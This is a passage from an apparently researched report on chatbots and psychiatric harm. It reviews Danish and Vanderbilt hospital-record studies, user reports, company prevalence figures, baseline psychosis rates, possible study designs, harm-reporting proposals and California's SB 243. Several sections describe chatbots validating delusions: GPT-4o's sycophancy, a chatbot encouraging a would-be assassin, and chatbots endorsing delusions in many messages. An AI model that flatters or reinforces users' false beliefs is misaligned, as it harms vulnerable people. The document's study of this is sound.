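No one can convert these shares of conversations into shares of people, either. Suppose the average user has 20 conversations a week. If each affected user has one distorted conversation that week, then 0.05% of conversations corresponds to 1% of users. If each affected user instead has 200 conversations, all of them distorted, the same 0.05% corresponds to 0.005% of users.

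### What doctors wrote down

Hospital records are better evidence of illness, because a clinician has examined the patient. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants, and reported the results in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*. Between September 2022 and June 2025, 53,974 patients had contact with these services, and staff wrote 10.7 million notes. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings that ChatGPT suggested.

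The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read them independently and then settled their disagreements. They concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, or 0.07% of all those whose records were searched. Eleven of these had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder. The rest had problems such as mania, compulsions or depression, with fewer than five patients in each category.

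The broad category of "might have harmed" included patients who had asked a chatbot about suicide methods or used one to count calories obsessively, for which a search engine or an app could have worked just as well. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that could help, for example to understand their illness or feel less lonely. Staff probably record problems more readily than benefits, so the similar numbers don't mean that harm and benefit are equally common.

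*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the Vanderbilt study by Zachary Bergson and colleagues, used a narrower definition. The researchers searched patient records for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes of the 73 remaining patients and classed 28 as having AI psychosis. Another 17 had used a chatbot without apparent effect, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The 28 AI psychosis cases were 0.013% of the 215,712 mental health patients the hospital treated between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Psychiatric News Alert.

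The raters also assigned the chatbot one of four roles that the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors had proposed in *The Lancet*. Torous explains the roles in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*

| Role | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Catalyst | The chatbot sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it |
| Amplifier | The chatbot makes existing symptoms worse |
| Co-author | The chatbot and the user develop a story that encourages the user to do something dangerous |
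| Object | The delusion is about the chatbot, for example that it has supernatural powers |

These distinctions matter because a chatbot does more harm in some of these cases than in others. Someone who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers would probably develop schizophrenia without the chatbot. But if a patient who has been managing an illness well relapses after staying up every night for a romance with a chatbot, the chatbot may be the reason. Torous's example of a co-author is the chatbot that encouraged a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen.

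At Vanderbilt, raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases and as the object in six, leaving about four in which it was a catalyst or a co-author. If the raters were right, chatbots worsened psychosis much more often than they started it.

But 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode, so at least seven of those 17 must already have had symptoms before the chatbot made them worse. It is hard to tell from a doctor's notes whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first. The researchers also used a rating system that nobody has validated clinically.

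Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after that date. GPT-4o's sycophancy may partly explain the increase, but far more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to hear about AI psychosis.

### Reports from users and families

Neither hospital search could find people who never saw a psychiatrist. Some of them may have contacted the Human Line Project, a support group that collects accounts of harm through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports to the project from August 2025 to February 2026. In 95 reports, people described their own experience, and the other 90 came from relatives, partners, friends and others close to the person affected.

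Pairs of clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 reports described delusions. The most common theme, in 47 of these, was a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Across all 185 reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide.

These accounts, like the spontaneous reports that drug regulators receive, cannot be used to calculate a rate. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection that provides no evidence of prevalence or cause. They could not verify any diagnosis. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 71% of the time on whether a report described delusions, and a third clinician settled the rest. Two of the researchers have funding from OpenAI for other work, and another runs the Human Line Project.

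Most of the reports that gave a date put the start of the harm between April and September 2025. This timing fits the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, the same month OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations. However, chatbot use was growing quickly, and newspapers were covering AI psychosis for the first time, which may have led people to blame a chatbot for recent events.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

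| | Cases | Population | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | All active users | One week, 2025 | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT | Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | All active users | One week, 2025 | 0.15% |
| Claude | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 1.5 million conversations | One week, December 2025 | 0.076% |
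| Central Denmark | Patients whom a chatbot may have harmed | 53,974 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | 0.07% |
| Vanderbilt | Patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | 0.013% |
| Human Line Project | 185 reports of harm | Unknown | August 2025 to February 2026 | None |

The Danish share equals OpenAI's by coincidence, since the two measure different things. If a Danish patient with schizophrenia told ChatGPT that the neighbours were following him, OpenAI would probably count him that week. The Danish researchers would count him only if he mentioned ChatGPT to a doctor, the doctor wrote it down, and the note suggested that ChatGPT had made him worse. A patient whose eating disorder worsened because she asked ChatGPT to count her calories could appear in the Danish figure but not in OpenAI's, which covers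 only psychosis and mania.

The populations differ just as much. OpenAI's percentage is a share of everyone who uses ChatGPT, most of whom are well, while the Danish percentage is a share of people already in psychiatric care, whether or not they use chatbots. As a share of the region's whole population, the Danish cases are about 10 per million residents a year, compared with 700 per million users in a week for OpenAI's 0.07%.

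The two hospital studies' results are more similar than their overall percentages, because the Danish study counted several kinds of harm and the Vanderbilt study counted only psychosis. The 11 Danish patients with delusions were 0.02% of all patients in that study, not far from Vanderbilt's 0.013%. Both percentages would be much higher as a share of patients with psychosis. If 5% of Vanderbilt's mental health patients had psychosis, the 28 cases would be 0.26% of that group.

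### Is the true figure higher or lower?

The hospital studies almost certainly missed most patients who use chatbots. Danish staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and mentioned them in the notes of only 126 patients, or one in 430. In nationally representative surveys that Moore and colleagues cite, 24% of American adults had used chatbots for mental health, and an estimated 8% of British adults used AI for emotional purposes every week. If only 10% of the Danish patients used chatbots, the notes would have missed 98% of about 5,400 users.

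Scaling up the 38 harmed patients in the same way, to about 1,600, would be a mistake, because a doctor is much more likely to write down that a patient thinks ChatGPT is sending him messages than that he uses it for recipes. Still, some harm must be missing from the notes too. The Danish search did not include other chatbots' names, although about a third of the Human Line Project's reports did not name ChatGPT. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg".

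A count of cases that involve a chatbot can also exaggerate the harm. Some of these people would have become just as ill anyway, and only a comparison with the baseline rate could show how many. Some delusions about AI may not result from using it. Twenty-eight Vanderbilt patients had such delusions but no recorded chatbot use, though some may have used chatbots without telling their doctors.

The number of Danish notes that mention chatbots rose over time, and Østergaard accepts that part of the increase in harmful cases probably reflects staff's growing awareness of the technology.

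Torous, who treats psychosis at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came. He is comfortable saying that chatbots very rarely act as a catalyst. His argument, like Nielsen and Osler's, counts more against a common effect than against a rare one. Torous also relies on how few patients blame AI when they come to hospital, but people who lack insight into their illness would seldom blame it.

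Clinicians at Vanderbilt had the opposite impression, and began their study because they had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Yet even after GPT-4o's release, they found only about one case of AI psychosis a month at a large medical centre. That is enough for a few doctors to notice but far too few to seem like a wave, so both impressions may be accurate.

Chatbots probably play some part in many more cases of psychiatric illness than the records show, but it is much less certain that they cause many more.

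### Who seems most at risk

People who already have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder are the most obvious group at risk. Østergaard argues that enough is known to call chatbot use risky for them, because chatbots tend to confirm what users believe. The warning is sensible as a precaution, and the Danish cases support it. But the Danish study included only psychiatric patients, so it could not show that they are at greater risk than other people.

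The evidence about people in the early stages of psychosis is somewhat better. First-episode patients made up 61% of Vanderbilt's AI psychosis cases but 29% of the patients who had delusions about AI without recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks that people whose psychosis is just beginning turn to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers" about their strange new experiences.

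With only 28 patients in each group, the margin of error is wide (about 42% to 76% for the 61% figure). Doctors may also question patients more thoroughly in a first episode, and so hear more about their chatbot use. The finding comes from one hospital, and others need to repeat it.

The typical age of onset adds to the concern. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and first episodes of psychosis are most common at those ages. But the people described in the Human Line Project's reports had a median age of 35. The 38 Danish patients had a median age of 28, close to the median of 27 for all patients in the study. Being young may therefore matter mainly because psychosis often starts then.

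Some people become ill with no known history of psychosis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reported one such case, a woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) reported that she had worked on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Knowing how chatbots work evidently did not protect her. A person with no history of psychosis can still have an unrecognised vulnerability to it, and psychosis often begins when something such as a strong drug or a breakup affects a vulnerable person.

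The share of affected users with no psychiatric history is unknown. In the Human Line Project's data, 32% of the people affected had a recorded earlier psychiatric diagnosis. This doesn't show that most had been healthy, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among people who reported their own experience, 55% had a diagnosis, and 8% had a psychotic disorder.

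Torous says public reports of harm often involve conversations of thousands of messages, a belief that the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps talking to it aloud. He also mentions lost sleep and isolation. Of the Human Line Project's reports, 23% described intensive use and 16% described lost sleep, but both figures are probably too low because many people were never asked.

Sarma's caution about heavy use applies to all of these, since they could be early signs of illness. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's vulnerability and heavy use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy to cause harm. This mechanism, which they call provisional, would explain why most heavy users come to no harm.

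*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) compares more and less vulnerable users in a survey of Americans aged 18 to 25, recruited through a website that pays people to answer surveys. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored high on a questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis. A high score warrants a proper assessment but is not a diagnosis.

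| Users who… | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| use AI chatbots several times a day | 22% | 10% |
| see AI as a therapist | 46% | 22% |
| see AI as a friend | 51% | 29% |
| say AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful | 28% | 9% |
| say AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17% | 3% |

The two groups were about equally likely to have tried AI and had sessions of similar length, but they differed in how often they used it and what they used it for. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it cannot show whether AI made people worse or people with symptoms turned to AI. Paranoid respondents gave paranoid answers about AI, which is to be expected, since they might have given similar answers about the police.

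These answers are also a poor guide to how common psychosis is. About 7% of all AI users in the survey agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them. That is 100 times OpenAI's figure for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some who agreed may have meant only that a chatbot had told them about online scams.

Men may be at greater risk than women, but the evidence is weak. Women made up 52% of all the Danish patients and 39% of the 38 who may have come to harm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the Human Line Project reports that gave a gender, men outnumbered women by 55 to 25. Nearly all of those reports came from relatives and friends, who may be more inclined to report some people than others.

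Even less is known about who is at risk of suicide. The Danish study found six patients with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the Human Line Project's reports include 11 cases of suicidal thoughts in addition to the four deaths. Established risk factors such as an earlier attempt presumably apply to chatbot users too, but these numbers are too small to show whether chatbots increase the risk.

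## What data would show how much harm chatbots cause?

To work out how many cases of psychiatric illness chatbots cause, researchers need a baseline rate to subtract from the current one. They already have a rough baseline for psychosis, because psychiatrists counted new cases for decades before chatbots existed.

### How many users would fall ill by coincidence

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year (margin of error 22.0 to 31.7). ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. At the pooled rate, 266,000 of a billion users would have a first episode in a year, or about 5,100 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health. Some of these people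 would discuss their delusions with ChatGPT, and relatives who found the conversations would suspect a link.

The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases when Chandra and colleagues wrote about it. At a rate of 5,100 a week, about that many would occur by coincidence every ten hours. Chatbots may still have harmed those people, but a collection that small can't show that psychosis has become more common.

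The estimate is rough because about four-fifths of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues found came from Europe, and rates vary widely even within one country. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* reports 31.2 cases per 100,000 a year in largely rural East Anglia, while *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* reports 63.1 in two London boroughs. At the London rate, about 12,100 ChatGPT users would develop a psychotic disorder each week. Half of the East Anglian patients were under 24 when they first reached psychiatric services, so if ChatGPT's users are younger than adults in general, more of them will fall ill by coincidence.

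### How small an excess would matter

If ChatGPT raised the incidence of psychosis by 1%, that would mean 2,660 extra cases a year, or one for every 376,000 users.

Such an excess would be hard to detect mainly because nobody knows the baseline to within 1%. The pooled rate implies 266,000 cases, with a margin of error from 220,000 to 317,000. Chance matters less, since it would move the total by only about 1,000 either way if someone could count every case. The baseline also changes over time. In the London boroughs it rose by 28%, from 49.4 to 63.1 per 100,000, in around ten years before ChatGPT existed.

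Chance also makes a small rise hard to detect in a single city. Among a million adults, doctors would expect 266 first episodes in a year, but the number would usually vary by chance between about 234 and 298. A 5% rise would add 13 patients, which is well within that variation.

### What OpenAI's 0.07% can and can't show

About 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder at any given time. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so its software would flag 700,000 people among a billion users. If ChatGPT's users resemble the general population, about 4 million of that billion have a psychotic disorder, more than enough to account for everyone flagged. The 0.07% figure is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT has made anyone ill.

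The 0.07% figure isn't evidence of safety either. Many people with a psychotic disorder are well in any given week, often because of treatment, and others wouldn't mention their beliefs to a chatbot. The figure would also barely rise even if ChatGPT did enormous harm. Suppose ChatGPT doubled the number of first episodes, adding 5,100 cases a week, and each person showed signs in their conversations for ten weeks. The software would flag 51,000 extra people at any one time, and the share of users flagged would rise from 0.07% to 0.075%. OpenAI warned that with events this rare, "even small differences in how we measure them" can change the numbers significantly.

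In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) at Vanderbilt write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures. But the Vanderbilt and OpenAI figures cover different groups of people over different periods, so even identical percentages would not have confirmed each other.

### What a usable estimate needs

Doctors first have to agree on what counts as a case. *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes that psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have been through such an episode settle on a definition, for example by a Delphi process, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds until they largely agree. At Vanderbilt, the raters disagreed on one classification in seven, and one of the 28 cases fitted none of the four roles a chatbot could play. A definition would work better if it left out the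 cause. If doctors record only the episodes that a chatbot seems to have worsened, they assume the harm that the study is meant to measure. They could instead record every first episode, and record chatbot use separately.

The estimate also needs a denominator, the number of people who could have become cases. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in an OpenAI study where the company says its method can count one person more than once. Someone with two accounts is counted twice, and someone who uses ChatGPT on two devices without logging in may be too. If the 1.2 billion were really 1 billion people, an incidence based on the larger number would be 17% too low, which is enough to hide a 5% or 10% excess.

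A third requirement is a measure of exposure. Someone who asks for one recipe a week and someone who talks to a chatbot all night both count as weekly users, though any harm probably falls mainly on the second. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) suggests that prolonged, night-time and solitary use may raise the risk. Researchers would also want to know which model version someone used and whether its memory of earlier conversations was on. Existing records are poor on all of this. Only 64 of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed said how long the person had used a chatbot. Moore and colleagues had complete conversations but still couldn't tell which model nine of their 19 participants had used.

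The baseline rate has to come from people of the same age and sex as the users, in the same places, as London and East Anglia illustrate. Researchers also have to follow users over time. Augustin and colleagues point out that most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment or follow-up, so it is often unclear whether a person had a new psychosis, a relapse of an undiagnosed one, or a strange belief that never amounted to illness. Follow-up would also help distinguish an episode that ends in a fortnight from the start of schizophrenia, which is a much greater harm.

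### When illness drives chatbot use

Even a study with all of this could reach the wrong conclusion, because early psychosis may itself lead people to use chatbots heavily, a problem epidemiologists call reverse causation. In the early phase, which can last for months, people sleep badly, withdraw from friends and look for explanations of odd experiences, and a chatbot is available at any hour.

Reverse causation alone can produce a strong association between chatbot use and psychosis. Suppose 50 of 100,000 young adults develop psychosis in a year, and chatbots have no effect on any of them. Among those who stay healthy, 10% are heavy users, while 40% of the 50 who fall ill have become heavy users because of their first symptoms.

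| | Develop psychosis | Stay well | Incidence per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20 | 9,995 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 30 | 89,955 | 33 |

Heavy users are six times as likely to develop psychosis, and a newspaper could accurately report this, though chatbots harmed nobody.

The obvious remedy, measuring chatbot use well before the first symptoms, could miss harm that happens quickly. If a chatbot can trigger psychosis within days, as may have happened to the sleepless woman whom Pierre and colleagues treated, then ignoring the last six months before diagnosis, for instance, would discard the weeks in which it did the harm.

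*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) tested whether users and chatbots influenced each other in the conversations that Moore and colleagues had collected. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. A statistical model in which influence runs both ways fitted the data better than one in which only users influence chatbots, by far more than chance could explain. This is evidence that chatbots don't merely echo a deluded user. However, all of these users had already come to harm, so the result can't show whether any of them would have stayed well without a chatbot.

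### Asking patients, and asking other people too

The easiest improvement would be for psychiatrists to ask every new patient about chatbots, as they already ask about drugs. *An Echo Chamber of One* calls this taking a "technological history". It would cover which chatbots the patient uses and at what hours, whether they have named the chatbot or think it sentient, whether it has influenced important decisions, and how they react to going without it. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends similar questions, as do Bergson and colleagues.

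Routinely asking patients about chatbot use would fix the worst weakness of the hospital studies, which is that staff recorded it only when they thought it was relevant. But some patients will not answer frankly. Sarma told López González that patients sometimes worry about being judged. The answers also mean little unless they are compared with those of other people the same age. Finding that 40% of patients with a first episode talk to a chatbot every day would be alarming if 20% of their peers do, but reassuring if 40% do.

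A case-control study compares people who have just had a first episode with similar people who haven't, by asking both groups about their earlier chatbot use. Suppose 30% of the patients and 20% of the others had been heavy users a year before. The odds of heavy use are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43 among patients and 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 among the others, so the odds ratio is 1.7. A study with 300 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for about one first episode in eight.

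Recruiting enough patients is realistic, since the London study found 558 people with a first episode in only two boroughs over two years. It doesn't matter much that psychosis is rare, because the researchers start with people who have it. The weak point is relying on memory, because patients and their families will have searched the past for a cause, while healthy people have had no reason to. Patients may therefore report more chatbot use than healthy people who used one just as much. Time-stamped chat logs would reduce this bias, but they wouldn't rule out reverse causation.

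### Comparing patients with themselves

People who use chatbots heavily may differ from those who don't in genes, childhood and many other ways that researchers can't measure. The self-controlled case series, which epidemiologists often use to study vaccines, controls for these differences by comparing each patient with themselves at other times.

Suppose 1,000 people each had an episode in a given year, and each used a chatbot heavily for three months of that year. If heavy use made no difference, about 250 episodes would fall in the heavy months. If 400 did, the rate would be 133 a month during heavy use and 67 a month otherwise, or twice as high during heavy use. A person's genes can't explain the difference, because they were the same all year.

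Bereavement could explain a link between heavy chatbot use and episodes of illness, since grief can lead someone to use a chatbot more and can also bring on an episode. The illness could also cause the heavy use. Researchers can check for this by looking at the weeks just before heavy use began. If first symptoms cluster there as well, the illness was probably driving the use. Comparing a person's months of heavy use with their other months also requires people whose use rises and falls. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for hours every day since 2023 has no months without heavy use to compare.

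### Before and after a model change

When OpenAI updates ChatGPT, the change affects hundreds of millions of people who did not choose it and mostly were not already ill, so reverse causation is much less of a worry. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 looks like an ideal one.

But the update lasted only days. Suppose ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, with 50 million of them in one country. In a normal week, about 256 of those 50 million would have a first episode, give or take about 31. If the update doubled the rate for a week, the increase would be clear in national records, provided people were diagnosed as soon as they fell ill. If it raised the rate by 10%, the 26 extra cases would be within the normal variation. In practice, even a doubling might be hard to see, because people often reach a psychiatrist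 months after their symptoms begin, so the extra cases would be spread over the rest of the year.

Before-and-after comparisons work well for sudden, large effects. *Changes in youth public psychiatric service utilization during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that psychiatric emergency visits and admissions among young people in Italy fell from 10.67 to 4.05 per 100,000 a week in the first lockdown. A chatbot update could not plausibly have nearly as large an effect on a whole population.

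OpenAI also rarely changes only one thing at a time. It had extended ChatGPT's memory that same April. In June 2025, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, and gave the voice mode more natural intonation. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August was a larger and longer-lasting change, but OpenAI was also adjusting ChatGPT's safeguards. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health and would relax the restrictions in most cases. A comparison of spring with autumn would therefore reflect several product changes at once, as well as more users and far more newspaper coverage.

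OpenAI could study this much better than outsiders can. It knows who received which version and when, and could run the same detector over conversations from before, during and after the April update. If possible signs of psychosis rose within days of the update and fell again when it was withdrawn, the change would be hard to attribute to a slow trend. The company has not published such an analysis. Moore and colleagues couldn't attempt one with their logs from 19 people, because 81.0% of the chats were with GPT-4o and only 11.8% with GPT-5.

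### Linking conversations to health records

Hospital records show who became ill but seldom include their conversations with chatbots, which companies hold without the patients' diagnoses. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to collect psychiatric patients' chat logs and compare them with the patients' histories and treatment. According to López González, Sarma hopes to find signs in the logs that predict an acute crisis.

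With dates on both sides, a researcher could see whether a user first mentioned a strange idea before or after the chatbot suggested it. Night-time messages would show whether the user was already sleeping badly. The study would also need logs from healthy volunteers to show how often the same signs occur in people who stay well. Starting with healthy people and waiting for some to fall ill would be impractical, because at 26.6 cases per 100,000 people a year, about 376,000 people would have to share their conversations for researchers to observe 100 first episodes in a year.

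People who volunteer their chat logs are also unlikely to be typical users. Someone who believes a company is spying on them probably won't agree to let strangers read their messages. Volunteers may also delete conversations they are ashamed of, or use a second chatbot whose logs the researchers didn't request.

### Randomised changes of behaviour

A randomised trial would be the best way to rule out reverse causation, because users' early symptoms couldn't affect which chatbot they were given. A company could randomly give half of a group of users its current chatbot and the other half a less sycophantic version, then compare how many in each half fall ill. Testing a safer chatbot against the one people already use is much easier to defend than designing a more dangerous one for the trial, which would be unethical.

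Comparing illness rates between a safer version of a chatbot and the current one would require very large groups. If p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly rates of illness, each group needs about 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. If the rate is 26.6 per 100,000 with the safer version and 10% higher, 29.26, with the current one, each group needs 7.85 × 0.0005586 ÷ 0.0000266², or about 6.2 million people.

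| Extra psychosis with the current version | Extra cases a year among a billion users | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 266,000 | 89,000 |
| 50% | 133,000 | 300,000 |
| 10% | 26,600 | 6.2 million |
| 5% | 13,300 | 24 million |
| 1% | 2,660 | 590 million |

OpenAI would need to include just under 5% of its users to detect a 5% difference, which is technically easy. Detecting a 1% difference would require roughly all of them. Finding out who became ill is harder. Denmark has excellent health registers but only about six million inhabitants, so a Danish trial could detect a 50% difference but not a 10% one.

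One way to make a trial smaller is to use a more common outcome, such as OpenAI's weekly flag for possible signs of psychosis or mania. With one week of data from about 2.1 million users in each group, a company could detect a fall in the share of users flagged from 0.07% to 0.063%. But a less flattering chatbot might lead users to keep their delusions to themselves or take them to a competitor, and the flagged share would then fall even though nobody's health had improved.

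The other option is to recruit people at high risk. Suppose 20% of patients with a psychotic disorder relapse within a year, and a sycophantic chatbot raises this to 25%. By the same formula, about 1,400 patients in each group would be enough. They would need close monitoring, as did the psychiatric patients in the varenicline trial, and the result would apply to relapses, not to first episodes. Still, this seems the most promising trial that could start soon.

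Østergaard has proposed smaller experiments in which, according to Aarhus University, volunteers would talk to chatbots while researchers measured changes in their thoughts, mood and brain activity. These could show how a chatbot shifts beliefs, but not how often it makes people ill, especially if the researchers sensibly excluded anyone who seemed fragile.

### Proposals for reporting harm

Even with these studies, people would need a place to report harm, because reports could reveal a new problem long before a trial ended. According to *An Echo Chamber of One*, clinicians currently see patients but not how the model works, developers have the conversations but little clinical knowledge, and regulators have powers but no signal to act on. The paper suggests that Britain adapt its Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports about medicines, and that regulators require companies to report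 incidents.

*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a vocabulary for such a scheme. It defines a digital adverse event as an unintended negative outcome, whether cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychiatric, that follows interaction with a digital system. The person filing a report would classify it by symptom, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and the system's features. As with a drug report, nobody has to prove that the product was the cause. But the definition is broad enough to include a user who felt lonely after an evening with a chatbot, and millions of such reports could make the serious ones hard to find. American drug makers have to expedite reports only of reactions that are serious and unexpected, and a chatbot scheme would probably need a similar threshold.

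The scheme would also share the problems of drug reporting, including that publicity affects how many reports are filed and that the reports don't show how many people use the product. Analysts could still use proportional reporting ratios to compare chatbots, but only if each report gives the model and version. A user's family seldom knows these, but the company does, so the company would have to be part of the scheme.

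Experts met on 29 January 2026 at an online workshop held by the Delft University of Technology with support from the World Health Organization. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) lists the workshop's recommendations, which include treating the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern and monitoring its effects on both short-term clinical measures and long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. One participant called for independent investment in testing. The recommendations aren't binding on companies and don't specify which data anyone should hand over.

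In October 2026 the AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference, at the University of North Carolina. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. Participants agreed on seven areas for research, starting with mental illness, crises and deaths, and on a plan to share research infrastructure and keep a continually updated literature review. Shared infrastructure could help a lot, because a case-control study needs the same questions and definitions at every hospital. But several of the coalition's backers are campaign groups, and the stated aim of its literature review is "to bridge research and advocacy". Companies will use that to dismiss unwelcome results, so the studies would benefit from published protocols and analysts with no stake in the advocacy.

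### Privacy

The main objection to sharing data is that people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Someone could lose a job or a marriage because of a leak, and removing names gives little protection when the conversations describe a person's family, work and town. Even without a leak, some users will stop mentioning suicidal thoughts if they believe that researchers or officials may read what they write, and they may have no one else to tell. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests keeping secure conversation logs that investigators could examine after a death, like an aircraft's flight recorder, but raises a similar concern about them.

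Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing some kinds of data than others. OpenAI already runs software over conversations to produce its weekly percentages. It could publish monthly totals, separate figures for each model version, and the software's error rates without exposing any user. For more detailed work, a company could keep the conversations on its own computers, let approved researchers submit analyses to run there, and release only the totals. This would protect users fairly well, but the researchers would have to trust the company to supply complete data.

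An ethics board allowed the Vanderbilt team to search 578,058 medical records without asking each patient for consent, because the data already existed and the risk was low enough. This is a precedent for studying chatbot conversations, but patients expect a hospital to keep records and use them for research under strict rules, and few people expect this when they open a chatbot. Explicit consent seems right for linking a named person's conversations to their health records, even though it will make the sample less representative.

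### California's count of crisis referrals

California created the first legal duty to report figures of this kind. Its SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. From 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and describe its procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

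A referral count is not a measure of prevalence. It is a count of notices and not of people, so one user in a long crisis may account for 50. It also depends on how readily the software reacts. Here are two invented companies, each with 10 million users, of whom 15,000 express suicidal thoughts during the year:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users with suicidal thoughts whom the software detects | 9,000 | 13,500 |
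| Notices to each of them | 1 | 20 |
| Notices sent by mistake | 0 | 130,000 |
| Referrals reported to the state | 9,000 | 400,000 |

By this count, Company B's chatbot would look 44 times as dangerous as Company A's, although B offered help to 4,500 more people who needed it. The count also leaves out psychosis and mania, and it can't show whether a chatbot contributed to anyone's suicidal thoughts or whether the notice helped.

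The law keeps the missing denominator, the number of users, out of the report. It bars identifiers and personal information to protect privacy, which is reasonable, but it also limits the report to a list of items that doesn't include that number. A company could choose to publish it elsewhere.

Publishing the number of crisis referrals gives companies a reason to keep it low. They could make the chatbot less harmful, but it would be quicker to make the detector less sensitive or to show one notice per conversation instead of several. SB 243 limits this somewhat by requiring "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and letting people injured by a violation sue, so a company that stopped referring suicidal users would risk a lawsuit. However, the law doesn't define those methods. Fear of lawsuits could also lead a company to show a hotline number at the slightest mention of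 sadness, until users learn to ignore it.

The counts could have one good use, which is to flag possible safety problems when referrals jump after a new model comes out and the company hasn't changed its detector. A yearly total would probably hide such a jump, because a week like that of the GPT-4o update would be combined with 51 others. Monthly counts of distinct users, along with the number of active users and the dates of any changes to the model or detector, would be far more informative and would identify nobody.

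## What can developers do for users at risk, and does it work?

A developer can try to detect which users are in trouble and treat them differently, or it can change the chatbot for everyone. OpenAI does both, and outside tests suggest that its newer models respond far better to delusional users than GPT-4o did. There is still no good evidence that fewer users come to harm as a result.

### Why most alarms would be false

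Suppose that 0.07% of users are having an episode of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is OpenAI's figure for users who show possible signs of one. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 630 of the 700 who are ill and about 9,990 of the 999,300 who are not. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are ill, is 630 ÷ 10,620, or about 6%. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, that share rises to about 39%, so most flags are still wrong.

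| Per million users | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ill users flagged | 630 | 630 |
| Ill users missed | 70 | 70 |
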